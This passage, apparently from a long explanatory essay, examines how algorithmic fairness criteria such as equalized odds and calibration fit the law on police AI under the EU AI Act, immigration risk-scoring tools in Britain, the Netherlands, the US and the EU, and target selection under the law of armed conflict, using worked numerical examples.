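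The European Court found two violations of Article 14 together with Article 8. The Swiss courts had not properly examined whether racial profiling occurred, and the government had not rebutted the presumption that it did. That presumption rested on the circumstances of the stop, the lack of a good reason for it, and reports of racial profiling by Swiss police. The Court did not require anyone to calculate how often Zurich officers wrongly stopped Black people. The decision is therefore useful to individuals, but it gives little guidance to an agency deciding how large a difference in error rates is acceptable.

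### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans police from using AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. It applies only to predictions about individuals, so it generally does not cover software like PredPol, which forecasts where crime will happen.

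The Act also restricts live face recognition in public places. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They also need a national law that permits it and, except in emergencies, prior approval from a court or independent authority. None of these limits depends on error rates.

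Other police systems, including many risk assessments, count as "high-risk". Their developers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when crime records guide patrols and patrols produce new crime records. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Where appropriate, they must state in the instructions how the system performs for particular groups. But the Act does not specify which error rates to equalise or how small a difference must be.

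Developers often cannot calculate group error rates without knowing people's ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as sensitive. A provision added in 2026, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, allows developers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes fairness audits easier but does not require any particular audit.

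The bans on police uses have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before the deadline. Stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review explains. Until then, the Act does not oblige a company that sells risk-assessment software to European police to examine its data for bias, though existing discrimination and data protection law still applies.

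The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of organisation uses them. A face-matching system that an intelligence agency uses only for national security is exempt, but the Act applies if a police force uses the same system to find burglars. The developer of an exclusively military targeting system therefore has no duty under the Act to look for bias, even though the system could have far worse consequences than a police database.

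### Whether any rule mandates a metric

None of these rules requires statistical parity, equalized odds, calibration or any other particular criterion, which leaves room for large differences between groups. In the British database results, for example, false matches at the 0.80 setting were far more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

Equal protection law would probably not stop an American police department from knowingly choosing this setting to find more suspects, unless someone could prove that the department wanted the racial effect. Under the Fourth Amendment, a judge would consider the evidence against the person arrested, not the gap between groups. A British force would find the choice harder to defend, because the gap is good evidence of a disadvantage and the force would have to explain why it did not use the 0.85 setting, at which false positives almost disappeared.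 From December 2027, an EU developer would have to examine its data for causes of the gap and act on them, but it could largely choose how to measure the improvement.

The law is clearer about which methods police may not use to equalise error rates. American and British law both make it very difficult to set separate thresholds by race, even to correct unequal error rates. Human-rights proportionality should also rule out levelling down (raising one group's error rate to match another's), since police could hardly call it necessary to put more innocent people under suspicion.

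## How do the criteria fare at borders, where nationality may lawfully count?

British and American police can rarely set different thresholds by race, but immigration officials treat people differently by nationality every day. France, for example, requires visas for Indian citizens who visit but not for Americans. Governments write such distinctions into law, so statistical parity between nationalities is not an aim.

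Nationality also correlates closely with race and religion. Most Nigerians are Black and most Pakistanis are Muslim, so suspicion of either nationality falls mostly on people whom discrimination law protects. Britain's Equality Act counts nationality as part of race but lets ministers authorise immigration officials to treat nationalities differently.

Fairness criteria are of little use in judging a visa requirement, which applies to everyone with a certain passport and may exist for diplomatic reasons. They become relevant when officials predict which applicants will overstay, lie or abscond, because those predictions can be wrong.

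### Refusals as evidence of risk

Agencies often base these predictions on their own past decisions. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two countries apply for a visa, and 100 in each group would break its conditions. Officers check applications from country A briefly, which catches 50% of the rule-breakers and wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else. They check applications from country B intensively, which catches 80% and wrongly refuses 10%.

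| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly refused | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly refused | 18 | 90 |
| Refusal rate | 6.8% | 17% |
| Rule-breakers among people admitted | 50/932 = 5.4% | 20/830 = 2.4% |

In the refusal records, B's citizens look two and a half times as risky as A's, although the true rates are equal. A program that scored everyone from A at 6.8% and everyone from B at 17% would be perfectly calibrated to those records, and it would send B's citizens back for intensive checks.

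This loop is harder to detect than the one in predictive policing, because people who are wrongly refused never travel, so they cannot show they would have gone home on time. Records of overstaying don't solve the problem, since in the example they make B look safer than A because the intensive checks removed more of B's rule-breakers. To learn the true rates, the agency would have to check a random sample from both countries equally closely and follow up the people it admitted.

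### Sorting visa applications

Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" that rated visa applications red, amber or green. Monckton Chambers, whose barristers acted against the Home Office, says that applicants with "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores. Officials then examined their applications more closely and sceptically, took longer to decide them and were much more likely to refuse them. The Home Office admitted having a list of riskier countries but would not publish it, according to Computer Weekly.

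The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, challenged the tool in court. Its legal director, quoted by the immigration law service EIN, described the same loop as in the example, in which a nationality's risk rating led to more refusals and those refusals fed back into the rating. The Home Office rejected the charge of racial discrimination, according to HuffPost UK. But it agreed in August 2020 to stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) reports. The case therefore produced no ruling on when a nationality score is lawful, and no figures showing how strong the feedback was.

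The Dutch foreign ministry has a similar system. Lighthouse Reports, a journalism collective, and the newspaper NRC found that the system had profiled millions of applicants for short-stay visas since 2015, using variables such as nationality, gender and age. Applicants it rated high-risk were moved to an "intensive track", which could cause long delays. The ministry's own data protection officer had warned of possible ethnic discrimination. In 2023 the Dutch privacy regulator summoned the foreign minister to explain the system, according to Dutch News' *Privacy watchdog summons for foreign minister over visa profiling* (2023).

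The system was still in use in March 2025, when officials last updated its entry, *Information Supported Decision*, in the Dutch Algorithm Register. According to the entry, the program uses simple if-then rules to compare each application with profiles drawn from past ones. The entry gives the purpose of the trip and the place of application as examples of characteristics in a profile. Most people apply in the country where they live, so the place of application would often reveal nationality even if the ministry removed nationality itself.

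Closer scrutiny can turn up grounds for refusal that a brief check would miss. So the fact that a profile is never itself a ground for refusal doesn't necessarily make its impact "minimal", as the ministry claims. The ministry also compares final decisions with the program's advice to make sure that officials don't follow it blindly. But frequent agreement could mean either that the advice is good or that officials defer to it.

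Since 2018, Canada's immigration department has sorted visitor visa applications with models based partly on past decisions. The system can find an applicant eligible in simple cases but cannot refuse anyone, so the main benefit it gives applicants is faster approval. An auditor should therefore check how often it misses eligible applicants of each nationality. If officers used to refuse too many eligible applicants from one country, the system will probably find fewer applicants from that country eligible.

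### Marriages and removals

Removing nationality from the inputs does not solve the problem, as another Home Office tool shows. British registrars must refer a proposed marriage to the Home Office if either partner is subject to immigration control. Since at least April 2019, an algorithm has rated each couple green or red, according to the Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity. A red rating means officials should investigate whether the marriage is a sham.

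The Home Office says the tool does not use nationality. Yet the tool gave red ratings to 20% to 25% of couples that included a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian, compared with about 15% for Pakistanis and 10% for Indians. These figures come from evidence in the First-tier Tribunal's *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023), a case about whether the Home Office had to publish the tool's criteria. The Home Office had disclosed only three: the age difference between the partners, the number of trips they had taken together, and whether the registrar had noticed unusual behaviour.

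Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the tribunal that the tool could reproduce any bias investigators had against a nationality, because the Home Office developed it from the outcomes of past investigations. Registrars' prejudices could also affect what they report as unusual behaviour.

Binns described another problem that would arise even if nobody were prejudiced. A large age gap might indicate a sham marriage in most communities but be normal in one minority. Suppose 900 majority couples and 100 minority couples have a large age gap, and 40% of the first group and 10% of the second are shams. A model that does not use nationality will give all 1,000 couples a risk of 37%. That is nearly right for the majority but almost four times too high for the minority. If the threshold is 30%, the tool flags every couple, including the 90 minority couples whose marriages are genuine.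 Letting the model use nationality could correct this, so a rule against nationality as an input can harm the people it is meant to protect.

The red ratings alone cannot show which of these explanations is right. They are selection rates, and nobody has published how many red-rated couples of each nationality turned out to be genuine. In EIN's *Marriages involving Greeks, Bulgarians, Romanians and Albanians are disproportionately investigated, PLP says*, the Public Law Project points out that only the tool's own results suggest these nationalities are more likely to enter sham marriages. The Home Office could learn more by having staff who don't know the ratings review a random sample of red and green cases.

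The tribunal accepted that there would be "some indirect discrimination" but let the Home Office keep the other criteria secret, because couples might adapt their behaviour to them. It did not have to decide whether the discrimination was justified. It also reasoned that the investigation, not the rating, determines what happens to a couple. But the Public Law Project, which later challenged the tool itself, says investigations are invasive and can delay a wedding.

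Even less information is available about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends migrants for particular decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training materials that mention deportations and the conditions of immigration bail. The data include health, vulnerabilities and GPS tracking records. Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, which gives a busy official a reason to agree. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that the tool covers removal cases involving about 41,000 people and that the government says it makes casework more efficient.

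The information regulator, the ICO, let the Home Office withhold parts of the documents about IPIC. Privacy International (2025) has since complained to the ICO that the tool lacks adequate human review. Without error rates for any nationality, nobody outside the department can apply any of the criteria to the tool.

### Detention without a release option

Since 2012, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whom to detain while their immigration cases continue. The tool is supposed to measure the danger a person poses and the risk that they will abscond. Evans and Koulish obtained its scoring rules through a lawsuit. *Manipulating Risk* (2020), their paper, reports that ICE had changed the scores for certain offences and the thresholds for each risk level, so that characteristics once rated low-risk became moderate-risk. One purpose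 was to fit the scores to staff's preference for detention, so that supervisors would override the tool less often.

ICE's risk assessment tool lost the option to recommend bond in 2015, according to The Intercept (2020). On 5 June 2017, ICE also removed the option to recommend release. In a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it was following an executive order on immigration enforcement. After the 2017 change, the tool could recommend only detention or referral to a supervisor, and it recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

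*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions just before and just after the tool stopped recommending release. Releases fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. Because the change was sudden, it is a much more likely cause of the drop than any gradual shift in who was arrested. Officers had rejected well over half of the tool's recommendations to release, but they almost never rejected a recommendation to detain, so human review did little to correct mistaken recommendations to detain.

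Hausman could not compare nationalities or races because the data did not include them. Even with complete data, such a comparison might not have revealed the problem. A tool that recommended detention for everyone would have a false positive rate of 100% and a false negative rate of zero in every group. It would satisfy equalized odds and statistical parity exactly, even though officers could not use it to identify who was dangerous.

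### Air passengers and pre-set criteria

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, has set stricter limits on this kind of prediction. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send governments passenger name records, which are booking details such as itineraries, payment and baggage. A police unit in each country automatically compares them with databases of wanted people and with criteria meant to identify unknown terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must then review every match. A Belgian human rights group challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

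The judges noted that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers had rejected the matches for at least five out of six people whom the automated checks identified. The positive predictive value was therefore at most 17%. It could be much lower, because a match that passes review justifies further examination but does not prove a crime. The figure also combines matches from the databases and the criteria, so we cannot tell how well the criteria worked alone.

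In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, regretted that the court had upheld the directive. The error rate alone is not a decisive objection, though. If staff catch a false match before anyone stops the passenger, the harm is a loss of privacy, which is much less serious than a wrongful detention. The objection is stronger if staff miss many of the false matches.

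Much of the judgment concerns how governments may choose the criteria.

1. People must set them in advance. The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review.
2. The criteria must never rest on race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or certain other characteristics. Even neutral wording is unlawful if it puts people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage.
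3. They must target people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism or serious crime, and take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt.
4. The police unit must review them regularly to reduce false positives, and must not pass on a match if it has reason to think the result is discriminatory.

The Court also objected to self-learning systems because, if nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, staff cannot review the match properly and the passenger cannot challenge it. A model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged may escape the first rule, but this objection still applies if the model is opaque. Simple written criteria, like trained models, can repeat investigators' prejudices. The European Commission says these criteria draw on past and current investigations and intelligence, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes.

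The list of forbidden characteristics does not include nationality, but a criterion based on nationality would still be unlawful if it put an ethnic or religious group at a particular disadvantage, as many would. This seems stricter than British law on indirect discrimination, because the Court did not mention a defence of justification for such criteria. Taken literally, the rule could prohibit using almost any travel pattern as a criterion, since most are more common in some ethnic groups than in others. How much it prohibits therefore depends largely on how large a disadvantage must be to count as "particular", which the Court did not specify.

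It also did not specify which rate to compare. This matters less here than in the COMPAS dispute because most matches are wrong. A large gap in the share of people flagged will therefore usually reflect a gap in false positives.

Passengers also have better access to the reasons than couples in the British marriage system do. They must be able to understand enough about how the criteria work to decide whether to sue. If they sue, the court must be able to examine the criteria, and the passengers must be able to as well unless state security is at stake.

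### ETIAS

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will apply similar checks to people who don't need a visa, such as British and American tourists. Under its 2018 regulation, software will compare each application with risk indicators for security, illegal immigration and epidemics. An indicator can combine nationality with age range, sex, place of residence, education and occupation.

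The regulation tries to prevent discrimination mainly by restricting the indicators' inputs. No indicator may be based solely on sex or age, and none may use information that reveals race, ethnic origin, language, religion, disability or several other characteristics. A match cannot lead to an automatic refusal, because a national official must assess the application individually. A board of fundamental rights experts also advises on the indicators.

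Rules on which inputs a system may use give weak protection when they allow both nationality and city of residence. If most people in a city belong to an ethnic minority, an indicator can target that minority without naming it. The Court's test for passenger data would catch this because it covers effects on the group. The Court based that test partly on the EU's general ban on discrimination, so it would be hard to confine to air passengers.

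The choice of statistics also matters. The regulation lets officials base indicators on unusually high rates of overstaying or refusal. Refusal rates raise the same problem as the example of countries A and B, since closer checks produce more refusals. Overstay rates are better evidence, but earlier screening affects them too, and measuring them requires accurate records of who has left.

Those records come from the EU's new Entry/Exit System. *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026) attributes the delay of ETIAS to technical failures in that system. By mid-October 2026, ETIAS still had no launch date and was unlikely to start that year (Rowland, 2026, *ETIAS*). It has therefore produced no results from which to calculate an error rate.

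### Faces at the gate

Checking a traveller's identity is different, because whether a face matches a passport does not depend on immigration law. The behaviour of a country's citizens cannot excuse a higher error rate for that nationality.

Which error harms an innocent traveller depends on the task. On a watchlist it is a false positive, but at a passport gate it is a false negative, when the software fails to match the traveller's face to the passport photograph. A false positive at the gate lets an impostor through. NIST's 2019 study found large differences in false positives, but it also found that, with lower-quality border-crossing photographs, false negatives were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. A border agency that tested only for false positives would miss that disadvantage.

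Errors can do more harm than delaying someone at a gate. In 2023 aid groups said that CBP One, an app that migrants in Mexico needed to book an asylum appointment at the US border, often failed to accept photographs of Black applicants. Their reports do not provide a measured error rate, but they suggest a harm that a test of completed matches would miss, because people whose photographs were rejected never reached the matching stage.

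### Within a nationality and between nationalities

For identity checks, an agency should compare both error rates across and within nationalities. Predictions of overstaying or absconding need different tests.

Within one nationality, everyone normally faces the same visa rules, so those rules cannot explain a difference between ethnic groups, religions or sexes. It therefore makes sense to compare these groups' false positive rates (the share of eligible people whom officials refuse). A gap is evidence of unfairness but does not prove it. Agencies often don't record ethnicity or religion, and may have to use a rough substitute such as place of birth.

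This test can also miss discrimination that works through nationality. Suppose 1,000 innocent people from each of two countries apply to travel. In country X, 90% are white and 10% are Black, and in country Y the shares are reversed. A program wrongly flags 2% of the applicants from X and 10% of those from Y, whatever their race.

| | White people wrongly flagged | Black people wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
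| Country X | 18/900 = 2% | 2/100 = 2% |
| Country Y | 10/100 = 10% | 90/900 = 10% |
| Both countries | 28/1,000 = 2.8% | 92/1,000 = 9.2% |

There is no racial gap within either country, but innocent Black travellers are more than three times as likely to be flagged overall. An agency has to explain the difference between countries X and Y before it can call the program fair.

Calibration is a more suitable test of that explanation than equal false positive rates, which are too demanding because true rates of overstaying may differ by nationality. Among applicants given a 10% risk score, about 10% should overstay, whichever passport they hold, and officials applying the same legal test should use the same threshold for everyone. Checking calibration for each nationality is at least feasible, because a visa officer can read nationality in the passport, whereas the US immigration agents in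 *Vasquez Perdomo* had to guess it from appearance.

The outcome used for calibration must be something other than the agency's own refusals. If the scores for countries A and B were calibrated to refusals, they would pass this test while treating equally risky people differently. Calibration also doesn't require an agency to rely on nationality when it could find out more about the applicant. If an applicant has visited five times and left on time each time, that history is much better evidence than the average record of everyone with the same passport.

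## How do distinction and proportionality in war compare with fairness criteria?

An immigration officer may treat travellers differently because of their passports. The law of armed conflict goes further and allows an army to kill people because they belong to the enemy's forces, even when they are asleep or retreating. A program that flagged enemy soldiers and civilians at the same rate would satisfy statistical parity, but an army that attacked everyone it flagged would break the law by attacking civilians.

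Fairness criteria can therefore apply only to other groupings, such as ethnicity, sex or disability. Even for these, the law of armed conflict doesn't require equal rates. It requires attackers to aim at lawful targets, avoid attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm and take enough care.

### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but the core rules are also customary law, which binds every party to a conflict.

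| Rule | What an attacker must do | Closest statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction (Articles 48, 51 and 52) | Attack only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives | Share of civilians wrongly flagged as targets |
| Civilian presumption (Articles 50 and 52) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and treat a house, school or place of worship as civilian | Chance that a flag is right |
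| Proportionality in attack (Articles 51 and 57) | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated | Share of the civilians present whom the attacker counts |
| Precautions in attack (Article 57) | Take constant care, do everything feasible to verify targets, and choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm | All of these, and whether anyone has measured them |

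An attacker can make a mistake without breaking these rules. In 2003 the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops besieged Sarajevo. It held that prosecutors had to show a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. A court applies that test to each attack separately, using the information the attacker had, so a system's overall error rates are only background evidence.

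Equal error rates do not make a targeting program lawful. A program that wrongly flagged 20% of civilians in every ethnic group as targets would have equal false positive rates, but an army probably could not lawfully rely on it.

### Status and conduct

In a war between states, whether someone may be targeted depends mainly on their status. An army may attack members of the enemy's armed forces at any time, unless they have surrendered, are out of action through wounds or sickness, or serve as medical or religious staff. Civilians may be targeted only because of their conduct, and only "for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting. Rebels in a civil war have no combatant status, so government forces must decide whom to target based on people's conduct and their function in an armed group. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian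 Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), sets out these distinctions.

A classifier would have to look for different things to identify soldiers and civilians who take part in fighting. A soldier remains a soldier from one day to the next, but a farmer who fires a mortar on Monday and returns to the fields on Tuesday may be a lawful target only on Monday. A program that used months of phone records to identify "fighters" would probably flag the farmer on both days.

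Lawyers also disagree about who belongs to an armed group. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, published guidance in 2009 that counts only people with a continuous combat function, so recruiters and financiers normally remain civilians. The US Defense Department takes a wider view, under which being part of a hostile armed group is enough, even without such a function.

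| People flagged | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 60 | 75 |
| Recruiters and financiers who belong to the armed group | 30 | 5 |
| People with no ties to it | 10 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value, ICRC view | 60% | 75% |
| Positive predictive value, US view | 90% | 80% |

Flags are less reliable for group A under the ICRC's interpretation of the law, but less reliable for group B under the American one. An auditor would have to choose an interpretation before deciding which group the program treats worse. By contrast, both sides in the COMPAS dispute agreed on what counted as a new arrest.

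### How much doubt is too much

The civilian presumption is about the chance that a particular person is a civilian, so equal error rates do not satisfy it. Suppose a program detects 90% of fighters and wrongly flags 5% of civilians wherever an army uses it. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which means that a flag multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 18.

| Place | Share of adults who are fighters | Chance that a flagged person is a fighter |
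|---|---|---|
| Near an enemy base | 20% | 82% |
| Market town | 1% | 15% |

In the market town, the presumption should protect everyone the program flags unless the army finds further evidence. Near the base the answer is less clear, because the treaty does not say how much doubt is enough. Read literally, the treaty would protect anyone whose status was in any doubt, and armies could hardly attack anyone who was not in uniform.

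Some governments have narrowed the rule. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The US Defense Department denied for years, in its manual on the law of war, that customary law contained such a presumption. Since 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people are civilians unless the information available indicates otherwise. Neither government expresses the required level of doubt or certainty as a percentage.

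The presumption implies that the threshold, whatever it is, should not depend on the person's race or sex. Long defends a similar single threshold for courts, which can leave groups with very different false positive rates. Juliette François-Blouin, a specialist in security law, describes an apparent departure from this principle in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*. She cites research finding that American forces had a lower threshold for killing men than women in drone strikes under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, because officials used "military-age men" as a category.

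Treating sex as evidence is different from demanding less evidence against men. In the Galić case, the tribunal said that clothing, activity, age and sex were relevant to whether someone was a civilian. Suppose 10% of the men and 0.5% of the women in a village are fighters, and the program described above flags one man and one woman. The man has a 67% chance of being a fighter, and the woman has an 8% chance. An army that requires 90% certainty should attack neither. If it required only 60% for men, it would attack the man, although there is a one-in-three chance that he is a civilian.

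François-Blouin accepts that most fighters are men. But 90% of the men in this village are civilians, and a program that flagged every man would flag all of those civilians.

### Civilians mistaken for fighters

SIPRI's report describes two ways a biased system can harm civilians. The system may misidentify them as targets, which mainly concerns distinction, or fail to detect them near a target, which distorts the judgement of proportionality. The report draws on published work, five interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. It is good evidence of how such errors could lead to violations, but it doesn't measure how often they happen.

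Misidentification is most likely when fighters wear no uniform and a program has to rely on proxies. Bruun and Bo, SIPRI researchers who summarised the report for the ICRC's blog, give the example of prepaid phone cards, which may suggest enemy activity but are also common among migrant workers. In this invented case, 5% of adults in each group are fighters, and 80% of fighters use prepaid phones.

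| | Settled residents | Migrant workers |
|---|---|---|
| Civilians who use prepaid phones | 10% | 70% |
| Likelihood ratio of a prepaid phone | 8 | 1.1 |
| Chance that a prepaid user is a fighter | 30% | 6% |

A program that flagged everyone with a prepaid phone would wrongly flag seven times as large a share of civilian migrant workers as of civilian residents. Both groups have the same share of fighters, so the gap arises because having a prepaid phone helps identify fighters among residents but hardly does so among migrant workers. Comparing false positive rates would reveal this fault. Even for a flagged resident, though, a 30% chance of being a fighter would be far too low to justify an attack.

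Other proxies could fail in similar ways. A program may mistake men who are hunting, or firing into the air at a celebration, for a group of fighters. It may treat a disabled person's shouting or failure to respond as hostile. François-Blouin warns that if most of a program's training pictures of armed people show Middle Eastern men, the program may learn to look for ethnicity and sex instead of a weapon. People are prone to the same error. She cites a 2009 study in which American cadets reacted faster and more accurately to images of guns if they had just seen Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing.

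Buildings pose a similar problem. A weapons depot is a military objective by its nature, but a house becomes one only if fighters use it, for example as a temporary command centre. A program has to infer that use partly from people coming and going, and it may misclassify a religious gathering as military activity. SIPRI's experts thought that the more a decision depends on human behaviour, the more vulnerable it is to bias.

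Recognising surrender is harder still. The workshop discussed a hypothetical loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It would not attack anyone with both arms above their head. But people from some cultures may surrender in other ways, and someone with an injured shoulder may be unable to raise both arms. Developers will also have few examples to learn from, because surrenders are rare.

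Most participants in the workshop agreed that an army could not lawfully use a weapon against people if its designers had ignored culturally specific ways of surrendering. Distinction is stricter than equalized odds in this case, because a weapon that was equally bad at recognising every group's surrenders would satisfy equalized odds but still be unlawful to use.

### Civilians whom nobody counts

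In the second kind of error, the program is looking for people to protect, so a false negative harms civilians. SIPRI's example is a detector trained without images of people in wheelchairs. The report gives no figures, but suppose that 50 civilians are near a target, that ten of them use wheelchairs, and that the detector finds 70% of those ten and 95% of the other 40.

| | Other civilians found (of 40) | Wheelchair users found (of 10) | Total counted |
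|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 38 | 7 | 45 |
| Equal rates at 70% | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Equal rates at 95% | 38 | 9.5 on average | 47.5 |

Equalising the rates at 70% would be levelling down. It would triple the number of civilians missing from the commander's estimate, from 5 to 15, and so make the judgement of proportionality worse. Equalising them at 95% would make the judgement better, but only because more people would be found.

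The original disparity can still decide who is attacked. Suppose a commander would call off any strike expected to kill more than 40 civilians. The law sets no such number, but armies have used numerical thresholds. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, the US defence secretary had to approve air strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians. Now suppose an office block and a rehabilitation centre each contain 50 civilians, and a strike on either would kill everyone inside. Nobody in the office block uses a wheelchair, while everybody in the rehabilitation centre does. The detector leads the commander to expect about 47 deaths at the office block and 35 at the rehabilitation centre, so the commander spares the office block and attacks the rehabilitation centre.

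If the detection rates were equal, the commander would attack both buildings at 70% but neither at 95%. Comparing the groups helps to find the problem, but equal rates alone would not solve it. An attack on the rehabilitation centre would also endanger anyone else inside, because the blast would reach people whether or not the detector had found them.

A commander who knew the detection rates could correct the count. Dividing 38 by 0.95 and 7 by 0.70 gives the true figures of 40 and 10. But the population may change during a war. SIPRI cites evidence that the share of people with disabilities can rise from around 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% in conflict. If the 70% detection rate applied to all of them, the detector would find 910 of 1,000 civilians in peacetime and 875 in wartime. A commander who still used the peacetime correction would estimate about 960 civilians, which is about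 40 too few.

The two kinds of error overlap more than SIPRI's division suggests. François-Blouin points out that if a system mistakes civilians near a target for combatants, the commander will leave them out of the expected civilian harm. Suppose a compound holds 10 fighters and 20 civilians, and software labels six of the civilians as fighters. The commander then expects to kill 16 fighters and 14 civilians. The attack becomes easier to justify because the anticipated military advantage looks larger and the civilian harm looks smaller.

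Proportionality in attack also concerns total civilian harm, not how that harm is divided between groups. Under Article 57, a commander who can gain a similar military advantage from either of two targets must choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. If one strike would kill six civilians from each of two ethnic groups and the other would kill eight from only one of them, the rule favours the second because it would kill four fewer people, even though a parity criterion would favour the first.

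### What armies must check

The duty to take precautions comes closest to requiring a test for bias. Armies must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and SIPRI argues that careless selection of training data, such as a developer relying only on data from Western media, can breach this duty even if nobody intended harm. Similarly, South Wales Police lost in *Bridges* because it had not done enough to find out whether its software was biased.

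According to SIPRI, whether biased results lead to a violation depends largely on whether the army could or should have foreseen them. If an army's own tests show that a detector misses 30% of wheelchair users, its commanders can't later call those errors unforeseeable. But armies should not be able to avoid responsibility by never running the tests. Making verification an obligation helps prevent this, at least where testing is feasible.

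François-Blouin goes further and argues that armies should not deploy systems with known bias. That seems too strict if the alternative is worse. Suppose human observers in the wheelchair example find 80% of each group. They would count 40 of the 50 civilians, while the biased detector counts 45. Banning the detector would remove the disparity but leave five more civilians uncounted. Using both would be better still, since together they would find about 49 civilians if their mistakes are independent.

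This assumes that the observers look for themselves, since an observer who just accepts the detector's count provides no independent check. SIPRI warns that programs may produce recommendations so quickly that verification turns into "rubber stamping", and that people tend to trust a computer's output too much.

Better data also has a drawback, because an army may have to put migrant workers under more surveillance to learn how they use phones, or a minority under more surveillance to learn how it holds its ceremonies. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted preferred to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to keep the weapons out of populated areas. Commanders would then have less need for accurate predictions about human behaviour.

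### Whether the ban on discrimination covers attacks

The law of armed conflict has its own rule against discrimination, the ban on "adverse distinction". The ban clearly covers people in an army's power, such as prisoners of war, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers decisions about whom to attack.

SIPRI takes its test for adverse distinction from the legal scholar George Dvaladze, who draws on human rights law. Roughly, the rule forbids treating people worse than others in a relevantly similar situation because of a characteristic such as race or sex, unless there is an objective and reasonable justification. It can also cover indirect discrimination, so an army that serves every prisoner the same meal may breach the rule if some prisoners' religion forbids that food.

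Attacking soldiers and sparing civilians would pass this test because soldiers and civilians are not in a similar situation. Civilians from different ethnic groups are in a similar situation, so if software wrongly flags 5% of civilians in one group and 1% in another, the army would have to justify the gap. This test would be the closest of the legal rules in this area to a comparison of false positive rates, although a good enough justification could make the gap lawful.

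The treaties offer some support for both views on whether the ban on adverse distinction applies to attacks. Article 75 of Additional Protocol I contains a broad ban, but it protects people "in the power of a Party to the conflict", and the protocol's articles on attacks contain no similar clause. However, Article 13 of the Fourth Geneva Convention forbids adverse distinction across the whole population of the countries at war, and the rules it introduces include a ban on attacking civilian hospitals. That suggests the principle was never only about prisoners, though it doesn't extend the ban to every targeting decision.

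SIPRI and Bruun and Bo both report that some states and experts apply the ban on discrimination to targeting, and both treat the question as open. Applying it to targeting seems better in principle. If the ban covered only people an army had captured, an army could check its targets carefully in one religious community and carelessly in another without breaking it. That army might still break other rules, such as Article 57, which requires constant care for all civilians. SIPRI argues that this duty already obliges armies to prevent discriminatory effects.

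### Detention and the lessons of the courts

Error-rate criteria fit wartime detention better than they fit attacks. The ban on adverse distinction undoubtedly applies to detainees. An army also knows whom it is holding, so it can count detainees by sex or religion, and it can release someone it detained by mistake.

An army may hold captured soldiers until active fighting ends, even if they are harmless, so detaining them doesn't require a prediction. But under the Fourth Geneva Convention, it may intern civilians only for serious security reasons and must review their cases periodically, so it has to judge what each civilian might do if released.

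Risk scores can help with that judgement, and an army can partly check them. Suppose that among released people with a risk score of 15%, 15% of those from one religious group later join an attack, compared with 5% of those from another. The second group's scores are too high, and the army is probably still holding some people from that group needlessly. The army cannot check the scores of people it never released, just as courts cannot check the scores of defendants they detain.

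In *Predicting Enemies* (2018), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, expected armies to predict who and where their enemies are with the kinds of algorithms that police and judges already used. Courts had already faced disputes over biased data, secret methods and the reliability of risk scores, and she argued that armed forces should learn from those disputes before facing the same ones. She was particularly concerned about what she calls a "double black box", in which officials conduct secret operations with software that nobody can easily explain. She recommends, among other things, that armies be open about how and when they use such tools and what law allows it.

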